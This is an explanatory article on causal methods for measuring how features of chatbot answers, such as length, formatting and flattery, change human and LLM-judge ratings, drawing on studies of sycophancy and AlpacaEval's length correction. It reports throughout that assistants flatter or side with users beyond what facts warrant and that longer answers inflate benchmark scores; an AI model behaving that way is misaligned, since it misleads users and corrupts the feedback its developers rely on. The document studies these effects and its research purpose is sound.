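# Measuring how specific behaviors of AI models change users' ratings of their answers

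## What it means for a way of answering to cause a higher rating

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge the answers, and they use the judgments to compare models and train new ones. A person's judgment depends partly on what an answer says and partly on how it says it, such as how long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it compliments the person who asked. Researchers in statistics, psychology and machine learning have tried to measure how much one of these properties alone raises or lowers the judgment when the substance stays the same.

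A feature is a property of an answer whose effect someone wants to measure, such as length, hedging or flattery. A rating is a person's judgment of an answer, given as a score, a vote between two answers or a report of trust. Answer quality is what the rating should measure, mainly correctness and usefulness. Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising users more than the facts warrant, and flattery is sycophancy in the form of praise.

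Typically, a developer finds that a version of its assistant that flatters users gets better ratings than another version, and wants to know whether the flattery caused the difference. There is reason to suspect it did. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, in which people read an assistant's advice about a personal conflict or discussed one with it. Participants randomly assigned a sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer working from existing ratings lacks the safeguard of random assignment. The flattering assistant may also be more accurate, write longer answers, or receive easier questions, and any of these could account for its better ratings.

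### Where ratings come from

Raters either score answers or compare them. The public PRISM dataset contains scores. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of them, from 1,396 participants who put a question to up to four models at once and scored every answer from 1 to 100. In the median conversation, a participant's highest and lowest scores for answers to the same question differed by 52 points. Before chatting, the participants had stated how much they cared about seven attributes, including factuality and helpfulness. Properties not on that list, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were associated with the scores at least as strongly as the text measures that Chen and colleagues had designed for the listed attributes. These associations may or may not reflect an effect on the scores.

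Training more often relies on comparisons. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason, which is that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, also from PRISM, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, dates the information to its last update and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct, longer and hedged, but a single vote isn't enough to tell which of these qualities caused the preference. Some raters also grade how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, according to a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

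To turn votes into scores, analysts mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a form of logistic regression. It gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

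Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, as *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) notes, and two automatic substitutes have become common. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time.

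So a judge may respond to a particular feature quite differently from people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human readers on 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had the same content, once as plain prose and once with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type). Four of the five judges chose the formatted version more often than the people did, a clear direction, though the sample is small. The people agreed with each other at a rate of only 0.53, close to chance, so they seem to have had no firm preference. Using a stronger judge helps, but only partly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias toward answers padded with innocuous filler fell from 0.547 for a small judge to roughly 0.13 for stronger ones, yet one of the strong judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

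Even high agreement with people would not show that a judge captures real preferences, because some of the answers it matches may be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people sometimes state a preference about content on which they have no real attitude.

### The counterfactual answer

Suppose an answer opens by calling the user's question brilliant. Its counterfactual answer is the same answer without the compliment and with everything else unchanged, including the facts, their order and the grammar. The compliment's effect on that one rating is the rating the user gave minus the rating the same user would have given the counterfactual answer.

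Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write this down for reward models, and the definition carries over to human raters. Let X be the user's prompt, Y(1) the answer with the feature, Y(0) the otherwise identical answer without it, and R the rating. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ],

where E stands for the average over all the prompts and answers of interest. "Treatment" is a word from medical trials, and here it means having the feature. Two variants average over only some of the answers:

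- ATT, the effect on the treated, averages the same difference over answers that do have the feature. It tells a developer how much ratings would fall if the existing flattery disappeared.
- ATU, the effect on the untreated, averages it over answers that lack the feature. It tells the developer how much ratings would rise if the plain answers began to flatter.

An analyst can observe how a user rates the flattering answer or the plain one, but not both, because reading the two in succession is a different experience from reading either alone. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The standard solution is to choose at random which answer each user gets. The two groups of users and prompts are then alike on average, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates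 the average treatment effect (ATE). Without random assignment, an analyst has to argue that the two groups are comparable or make them comparable.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 200 answers, half are flattering and half are plain, and 30 of the flattering answers and 70 of the plain ones are good. Raters give a plain answer 8 if it is good and 5 if it is poor, and flattery adds 0.5 in either case.

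| Answers | Flattering | Plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 answers, mean 8.5 | 70 answers, mean 8.0 | +0.5 |
| Poor | 70 answers, mean 5.5 | 30 answers, mean 5.0 | +0.5 |
| All | 100 answers, mean 6.4 | 100 answers, mean 7.1 | −0.7 |

Each compliment raises a rating by 0.5 points, but flattering answers are still rated 0.7 points lower on average because fewer of them are good. The share of good answers is 40 percentage points lower among flattering answers, and a poor answer is rated 3 points lower than a good one, so the difference in quality lowers their average rating by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. An analyst who looks only at the bottom row will wrongly conclude that flattery lowers ratings by 0.7 points.

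The remedy is to compare like with like. Among good answers the difference is 0.5, among poor answers it is 0.5, and the average of the two is the true effect. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, give the general rule. With T for the feature, Y now for the rating and C for whatever the analyst must hold fixed (here, quality),

ATE = E_C[ E(Y | T = 1, C) − E(Y | T = 0, C) ].

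To calculate the effect, we group the answers by C, find the difference in average rating between answers with and without the feature in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size.

The three effects are equal here only because flattery adds the same amount to every answer's rating. Suppose it adds 0.2 to a good answer and 0.8 to a poor one, since users may enjoy a compliment more when the answer offers little else. The ATE is still 0.5. But 70% of the flattering answers are poor, so the ATT is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, and 70% of the plain answers are good, so the ATU is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Removing flattery from the answers that have it would therefore lower their average rating by 0.62, while adding it to the plain answers would raise theirs by only 0.38.

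Everything above treats quality as a **confounder**, something that affects both the feature and the rating and so creates an association between them that the feature didn't cause. That fits a model that tends to add praise to its weak answers. The subject of the conversation can also be a confounder. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human annotators found excessive praise in none of GPT-5.4's answers to economics exam questions and in 49.6% of its answers on moral reasoning tasks. If people also rate moral advice more generously than economics answers, excessive praise will appear to raise ratings even if it has no effect. An analyst can adjust for a confounder only after measuring it, and no test on the ratings can show that every confounder has been identified.

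The same numbers could also arise if the developer instructed the model to flatter, both versions got the same questions, and the instruction made the answers worse, since a model that praises the user's plan leaves out what is wrong with it. Quality is then a **mediator**, because flattery changes quality and quality changes the rating. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) calls the part of the effect that goes through the mediator the indirect effect and the remainder the direct effect. Here the direct effect is +0.5 and the indirect effect is −1.2, so flattery really does lower the rating by 0.7 points overall. An analyst who adjusts for quality will report only the direct effect of +0.5, and a developer who acts on that figure will see ratings drop.

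A way of answering may itself change the quality of the answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, a 2025 paper, reports such a change even though its instructions for making answers warmer required all factual details and technical accuracy to stay the same. Ratings alone can't show whether quality is a confounder or a mediator. That takes knowledge of how the answers were produced, or an experiment.

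Comparison within groups also needs **overlap**, also called positivity: comparable answers must exist both with and without the feature. Suppose none of the flattering answers were good. The good row of the table would then have an empty cell, and an analyst could not use the ratings to estimate how flattery affects a good answer. The analyst could assume that the effect is the same for good answers as for poor ones. But in the variant above, where flattery adds 0.2 to good answers and 0.8 to poor ones, that assumption would give an estimate of 0.8 for good answers, four times the true effect.

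### Why text is a hard case

A feature of an answer, such as praise, is expressed in the same words as the content, whereas a doctor can record which drug a patient takes separately from the patient's age. For example, the sentence "Your argument about inflation is superb" praises the user, identifies the topic and judges the argument. Removing the praise would also change the judgment.

Comparing whole texts avoids the difficulty but is of little use. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of a lecturer who wants a course description that will attract students. Almost no description recurs word for word, so the records contain nothing to compare a given description with. A description that worked for one course also could not be used for all the others. The lecturer can instead use knowledge about features, such as whether a concrete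 description attracts more students than an abstract one.

To measure the effect of a feature, the analyst would like to hold the rest of the text fixed to remove confounders. But the estimate also requires overlap, meaning that answers that match on everything adjusted for must include some with the feature and some without it. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that, given the full text of an answer, the probability that it has the feature is either 0 or 1. Adjusting for the full text therefore leaves no matching answers that differ in the feature.

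*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes a less visible case of the same problem. An analyst wants to know whether positive reviews make readers buy, and must adjust for the product, since films and books differ both in how well they sell and in how positively people review them. The reviews read "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" A numerical summary of each full review will capture "book" and "movie", which the analyst needs for the adjustment, but also "loved" and "hated", which are the feature being studied. A more detailed summary separates positive from negative reviews more cleanly, leaving fewer that can be compared with each other, while a summary with too little detail leaves some of the confounding in place. Statisticians have built methods that learn a summary of the text without the feature, but these work only as well as they separate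 the feature from the rest of the text.

Analysts usually use a classifier or a word list to decide which answers flatter, and both make mistakes. Pryzant and colleagues proved that these mistakes only shrink the estimated effect, and never reverse its sign, if the labels are better than chance, the true effect runs in the same direction for every kind of text, and the analyst has adjusted for the confounding parts of the text. For example, if 10% of the answers labelled flattering are plain, and 10% of those labelled plain are flattering, a true effect of 0.5 is estimated as 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.4. In their simulations, estimates became unreliable once the labels were less than 80% accurate.

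People can disagree widely about how sycophantic a response is, so their labels are not a definitive standard for measuring sycophancy. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, and compared an LLM judge's scores with those of five people. The raters agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic (a mean kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but barely agreed on how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5 (a kappa of 0.21). The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the raters' average. The raters included Keough and three relatives, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though there is no obvious reason why relatives would agree less than strangers.

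Features of responses are also correlated with each other, and Keough's audit gives the clearest figures. In a sample of 1,200 responses, sycophancy scores rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The correlation was much stronger in some categories of prompt, reaching 0.55 where the user claimed authority in order to press a false statement and 0.51 where the user proposed something unethical. It was −0.16 where the user openly demanded praise, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and gushing. Keough could not separate two explanations for the positive correlations. The LLM judges may give longer responses higher sycophancy scores because of their length, or longer responses may contain more sycophancy, since praise adds words. The negative correlation is evidence against a pure length bias in the judges.

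The audit contains no user ratings, but anyone who regressed ratings on its sycophancy scores would partly be measuring the effect of length. They would also partly be measuring the effect of accuracy, because responses with worse sycophancy scores also got worse truthfulness scores (a correlation of 0.40). However, the same judge gave both scores in one pass, so one may have influenced the other.

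An intervention that changes several features at once is a **bundled treatment**, and its effect cannot be attributed to any one of them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) formalizes this using D for the feature of interest and B for every other feature of the message that affects the outcome. The goal is to measure the effect of changing D while B stays fixed. Simply comparing messages with and without D measures this effect only if B does not vary with D, and in natural language B nearly always varies with D.

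Deliberately made messages have the same problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) built a high-sycophancy and a low-sycophancy chatbot and had people rate both. The high version scored higher on uncritical agreement by 2.17 standard deviations, on obsequiousness by 1.85 and on excitement by 0.46. If users had liked that chatbot better, any of the three could have been the reason. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the original PRISM participants, several traits also changed together. Fine-tuning models on individual users' preferences raised the sycophancy score by 0.53 from 2.17 and lengthened answers by about 300 characters from roughly 880. Controlling for length reduced the estimated link between sycophancy and preference on each measure of preference.

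Whether an estimate of flattery's effect on ratings should adjust for length depends on what one wants to know. If flattering answers just happen to be longer as well, length is a confounder and the estimate should adjust for it. If the compliments themselves make the answers longer, length is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

Random assignment doesn't separate the effects of features that vary together. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that experimenters can usually randomize only whole texts, even when the feature they care about is only part of the text. We can be confident that the 9% in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is the effect of the whole sycophantic version compared with the whole alternative. To attribute it to validation alone, one must also argue that the versions didn't differ in any other important way.

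Feder and colleagues raise a related worry, that a treatment may have hidden versions. "Great question!" and three paragraphs praising the user's intellect are both flattery, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Editing an existing answer comes closer to the ideal comparison, but a language model told to remove the flattery may also fix the typos. Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice because of such off-target changes.

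### Effect, merit and harm

People who argue about flattering chatbots tend to conflate three questions: whether a feature of an answer changes its rating, whether it changes the rating by more than the answer's quality justifies, and whether that change is bad for the user. Each question needs different evidence, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to another.

The treatment effect is the change in rating that a behavior causes, and it depends heavily on the comparison answer. Cheng and colleagues found that users rated a sycophantic assistant higher than one that did not side with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make economic and social decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot that already flattered measurably and some with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy lowered both perceived usefulness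 and enjoyment. The two findings are compatible if people like some validation but not too much, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level users prefer. The tasks also differed, and people discussing their own quarrel may want something different from an assistant than people dividing a portfolio.

Judging whether a change in rating is deserved requires a measure of quality that does not come from the rating. For example, a user who gave the Ramaphosa answer credit for its hedge made no mistake, because presidents change and the model's information only ran to a certain date. In the worked example, the half point for flattery is undeserved only if a compliment adds nothing useful, which is a fair assumption for a tax question but less obviously so for someone who is grieving. The 1.2 points that flattery loses by making the answers worse are a loss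 the ratings should show.

Requests for personal advice rarely have a known correct answer. For their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues used judgments from a Reddit forum, choosing disputes in which the community had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. This standard is rough, but it gives grounds for saying that answers siding with that person were rated higher than they deserved.

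To tell whether a behavior harms users, researchers have to measure outcomes other than the rating. In live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, users of the sycophantic assistant judged themselves about 25% more in the right than users of the other assistant, and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that on tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot did better than people with no chatbot, by 0.12 standard deviations. This does not show that flattery is harmless, because the people with no chatbot went without its information as well as its compliments. A feature can also win votes it does not deserve without hurting anyone, as tidy bullet points probably do.

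## Regressions on ratings that people have already given

Developers and researchers already have large collections of rated answers. The easiest way to study a feature is to label it in those answers and fit a regression, because this requires no new experiment. The regression estimates how ratings change with one feature when the other labelled features stay the same. This estimate equals the feature's effect only if the labels cover every confounder and measure each one accurately, and published regressions fail to meet these conditions in different ways.

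### Labelled features and human votes

An early attempt concerned sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They had one language model, Claude 2, propose features, and merged those that overlapped. Another, GPT-4, then compared the two answers in each pair on every feature. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, more assertive or funnier, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. Each comparison produced a label φ, equal to +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The regression used 23 features:

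P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of feature differences in place of the difference between scores. Sharma and colleagues estimated the unknown weights α by Bayesian methods. They started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then updated that assumption using the votes. The assumption keeps the 23 weights from fitting noise, but it also pulls every estimate somewhat toward zero.

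The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so a couple of dozen readable labels predicted choices nearly as well as a large model given the full text. This accuracy doesn't show that the weights measure effects, because a feature that tends to accompany good answers helps predict votes just as well as one that causes those votes.

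No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features. Truthfulness also helped. Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitted it with one feature removed at a time. Belief matching ranked near the top every time, though assertiveness sometimes ranked above it.

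Removing a known feature shows how far the estimates would move if a similar one were missing, but is less informative about features unlike any on the list. The list did not include word count, although its labels for concise and thorough answers partly capture length. Leaving out word count could matter, because controlling for length weakened the link between sycophancy and preference in *PRISM-X*.

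A preference for answers that agree with the user can also be justified, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The weight that Sharma and colleagues found on matching the user's beliefs therefore probably reflects a preference for both sycophancy and justified agreement. Their truthfulness label should have separated the two, but only to the extent that GPT-4 judged truthfulness correctly.

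### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues worked with scores instead of votes, from 7,978 PRISM conversations with 21 models of late 2023. They computed twelve features from the text of each answer and fitted

rating = a(conversation) + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂x₁₂ + m(model) + p(position) + error.

The x's are the features and the b's are their weights. Each conversation has its own constant a, each model its own m, and each screen position its own p. Each weight is the change in rating, on the 100-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature among answers to the same prompt.

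| Feature | Measured by | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | word count, on a log scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Formatting | lines with lists, headings or bold type | +1.93 |
| Coherence | no cut-off ending, repetition or invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the user | closeness to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |
| Viewpoints | phrases that introduce other views | +0.65 |
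| Positive sentiment | automatic sentiment score | +0.19 |
| Validation | stock phrases of praise or agreement | +0.09 |
| Caution | warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Density | numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal | refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length has by far the largest weight, with a standard error of only 0.31. Validation has a weight of just 0.09. This is consistent with the result on belief matching, because validation was measured with a list of set phrases such as "thank you for sharing", whereas GPT-4 judged whether the whole answer sided with the user. Matching against a word list also produces many errors, which usually shrink the estimate, so the low weight does not show that flattery has no effect on ratings.

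The constant for each conversation removes whatever its answers have in common. A hard prompt or a generous participant shifts all the scores together, so it cannot create an association between length and rating. The constant for each model removes the average advantage of a model that both writes at length and answers well. Other differences in quality between answers to the same prompt remain. If models write more about subjects they know well, their longer answers will also tend to be better, and the weight on length will partly reflect that knowledge. Chen and colleagues had no measure of factual correctness to hold fixed.

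In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two answers from the same model, which allowed a stricter comparison. The weight on length dropped to 1.84. The weight on relevance also shrank, from 3.69 to 1.12, as did the weight on refusal language, from −2.14 to −0.81. Part of the decline may reflect how similar two answers from one model are. The direction of these associations looks solid, but their size depends heavily on which answers people compare.

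Most of the variation in ratings comes from sources other than the twelve features. Model and position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

The 5.56 points for length are also an average over different situations and people. In conversations about controversial topics the weight was 1.68 points higher than in conversations on a subject of the participant's choice, and it rose by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. To compare people, Chen and colleagues divided each participant's ratings by that person's usual spread. On this scale the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower. The data can't be used to identify these people, though, because participants held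 a median of only six conversations, and the length weights from one random half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with those from the other half.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a developer could learn what people care about by asking them. Participants had rated the importance of seven attributes beforehand, and the researchers used one text feature to stand for each attribute, such as density for factuality. People who called an attribute important did not reliably give more weight to its text feature. The average difference was 0.08 points per standard deviation of stated importance, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference rose to 0.93 when the attribute was instead measured by how other participants had perceived each model. People who said they valued factuality favoured models that others found factual, which suggests that the text features were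 poor measures of the attributes and that participants knew their own priorities better than the first result implies.

Those priorities, taken relative to one another, did not predict how much a person rewarded length, but written requests for shorter answers did. Participants who had made such requests in their feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight afterwards, by 0.68 points per standard deviation of requests. A regression with no personal information correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers, and adding people's written requests improved this by only 0.13 percentage points.

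### Adding a separate score for quality

A regression of this kind is more informative when someone has also judged the quality of the answers separately from the vote. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used data from a medical platform on which more than 730 clinicians cast 26,804 votes between answers without knowing which of 13 models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure.

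Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between a model's popularity and its safety as negative, but it is close to zero. Across the twelve models with listed scores, the correlation between preference and mean harmlessness is about −0.07. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8%. However, DeepSeek-Chat came third in preference and had the lowest failure rate, 5.0%. The correlation was positive among short answers (0.25) and slightly negative among long ones (−0.14). The models also faced different tasks. Those that can read images received more of the hard cases, including electrocardiograms, where failures were extremely common.

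Individual votes avoid that problem, and they favour safer answers. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also scored both answers. The chosen answer had the lower harmlessness score in only 4.0% of these and the lower accuracy score in 2.1%. In another 42%, the answers tied on harmlessness, so either something else decided the vote or the five-step scale was too coarse to show the difference.

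Elhassan and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to these votes with different sets of predictors and compared their pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing:

| Predictors | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

They conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does. However, the first two rows add up to far more than 0.731, so the two sets of predictors mostly explain the same votes. Adding the other features to a regression that already includes accuracy and harmlessness improves the fit by 0.180. This is the most relevant figure because it reflects how well presentation predicts votes between answers that the clinician considered equally safe and accurate. Calculating it requires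 a separate quality score. Still, it is odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign makes an answer worse.

The score is also not fully independent of the vote, since the same clinician gave both. A clinician who likes how an answer looks may also rate it as more accurate, and adjusting for accuracy will then remove part of the effect of its appearance. Elhassan and colleagues use the analysis to explore possible mechanisms and make no causal claim.

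Purely random mistakes in a quality score cause a different problem, because adjusting for the score then removes only part of the bias. In the worked example of 200 hypothetical answers, the raw difference was −0.7 points and the true effect of flattery was +0.5. Suppose the person judging quality mislabels one answer in ten, at the same rate for good and poor answers, whether or not they flatter. The group labelled good will then contain 34 flattering answers, 7 of which are actually poor, and 66 plain ones, 3 of which are actually poor. The mean ratings in that group are 7.88 for flattering answers and 7.86 for plain ones, a difference of 0.02, and the group labelled poor gives the same difference. Adjusting for a quality label that is right 90% of the time therefore moves the estimate from −0.7 to +0.02, which removes only 60% of the bias.

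### When users' goals shape both the question and the rating

A confounder can also be something about the rater, which no measure of the answer will capture. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, observe that in much preference data the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Expertise therefore affects both which answers a person sees and how they rate them, and a user's goal can do the same.

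Comparing answers to the same prompt removes any tendency of experts to give higher or lower scores overall, but it doesn't account for differences in what experts and laypeople like. Suppose jargon raises an expert's rating by one point and lowers a layperson's by one. If half of all users are experts, the average effect is zero. But if nine in ten of the conversations in which the answers differ in jargon come from experts, the regression will estimate an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. A developer who adds jargon everywhere because of that estimate will leave the average rating unchanged and make the answers worse for half the users.

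An analyst who knew each person's goal could estimate the effect separately for every goal. This requires overlap within each group, meaning that people with a given goal must have rated answers of every relevant kind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens without this overlap, again with hh-rlhf. One part of that dataset contains requests for help, with votes for the more helpful answer. Another contains attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, with votes for the more harmless answer. The goal therefore always matches the type of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic votes for the missing combinations, such as the more harmless of two answers to an ordinary request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to vary the share of training pairs in which the goal matched the prompt type, from 100% down to 50%, where the two are unrelated. They then trained reward models that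 received the goal as an input.

When goal and prompt type matched in 100% of the training data, the simplest reward model correctly predicted 64.1% of votes on new matched pairs but only 54.9% on mismatched pairs, little better than chance. When they matched in 50% of the training data, it predicted 60.0% of votes on mismatched pairs. A more complex design trains the model to discard information about the prompt type. At a 90% match, this raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 55.9% to 58.9%. At a 100% match, it could not make up for the lack of mismatched pairs in the training data and scored 53.5%, below the simplest model.

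These results concern prediction by reward models, using partly synthetic votes, rather than the effect of a feature on people. The experiment also made the task easier by supplying the goals, which real users seldom state.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show a similar shortage for features that go together. Take two features that both raise ratings, say length and formatting. A pair of answers helps to tell which of them counts for more only if one answer is longer and the other has more formatting. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

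1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two features conflict in half of all pairs when they are unrelated, in 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and in 14% at 0.9. In a test with truthfulness and instruction-following as the features and votes computed by a formula, reward models trained on uncorrelated features correctly predicted 64.5% of the votes on conflicting pairs, compared with 57.8% for those trained at a correlation of 0.9. A larger dataset compensates for this only slowly, because most of the added pairs are uninformative too.

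As a remedy, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose planning how ratings are collected instead of analysing whatever has accumulated. Researchers would assign prompts to raters at random, so that experts and laypeople judge answers to the same questions. They would generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature and spread them evenly across groups of users. They would focus on the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are least certain, and ask raters to explain their choices. The proposal is for future work, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not try it.

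The reasons people give for their choices may reveal their goals, but they are a poor guide to the features that changed their ratings. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that these reasons were closely associated with how well people thought the answer did on the attribute in question (a standardized association of 0.55), but barely associated with the measured difference in length (0.03).

Random prompts have a drawback for studying flattery, because praise for somebody else's question does not flatter the rater. For this feature, it makes more sense to let people ask their own questions and randomize how the assistant replies, as experiments with flattering and critical assistants do. Pairs of answers that differ in a single feature address the confounders in this kind of data most directly, provided that someone can change that feature without changing the rest of the text.

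## Removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval win rates

When a feature can't be changed without altering the rest of the answer, an analyst can still use a regression to predict the rating at another value of the feature. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, does this for length. Its ratings come from an LLM judge used to approximate human votes, so the results describe an LLM's ratings rather than people's.

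The benchmark has 805 fixed instructions, which represent what users typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage.

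At first the makers of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, because people in the data they examined had a similar preference for long answers. Then developers began to compete on the public leaderboard, where long answers raised a model's win rate. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to give as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

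### The regression

They model the judge's verdict on each pair of answers as

P(tested model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the tested model *m* and the baseline *b*.
- φ_m · tanh(d / s) is the contribution of length. Here *d* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three 0.995, so extra text counts for less and less. The coefficient φ_m sets how much length matters for this model.
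- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x is the contribution of the instruction *x*. The value γ_x is high where the baseline tends to do badly, and the ψ's let some models profit from that more than others.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for each instruction by fitting all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recompute the win probability for every instruction and take the average.

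Suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ_m = 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). On one instruction, its answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's, and the standard deviation is 800, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(0.75) = 0.51. The instruction term is 0.2. Then z = −0.4 + 0.51 + 0.2 = 0.31, and the model has a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, z = −0.2 and the chance is 45%. According to this regression, the model is favored on this instruction only because its answer is longer.

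The length-corrected score can still be read as a win rate. It lies between 0% and 100%, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

### A direct effect with length held fixed

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict. Later work often calls length a confounding factor instead, as *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does when it reuses the regression. But the length of an answer can't influence which model wrote it, as a confounder would have to. The raw win rate is therefore a sound measure of which model's answers the judge prefers as written. The adjusted win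 rate measures how much of that preference would remain if the answers were equally long.

Statisticians call this quantity a **controlled direct effect**, a concept that *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* credits to Robins and Greenland. It is the effect of a treatment when the mediator has the same fixed value for everyone:

CDE(ℓ) = E[Y_1ℓ] − E[Y_0ℓ].

Here Y_1ℓ is the verdict if the tested model writes an answer of length ℓ, and Y_0ℓ is the verdict if the baseline writes one of that length. AlpacaEval sets the difference in length to zero instead of choosing one length for all 805 instructions. Because the baseline scores 50% against itself, the controlled direct effect is the length-controlled win rate minus 50 percentage points.

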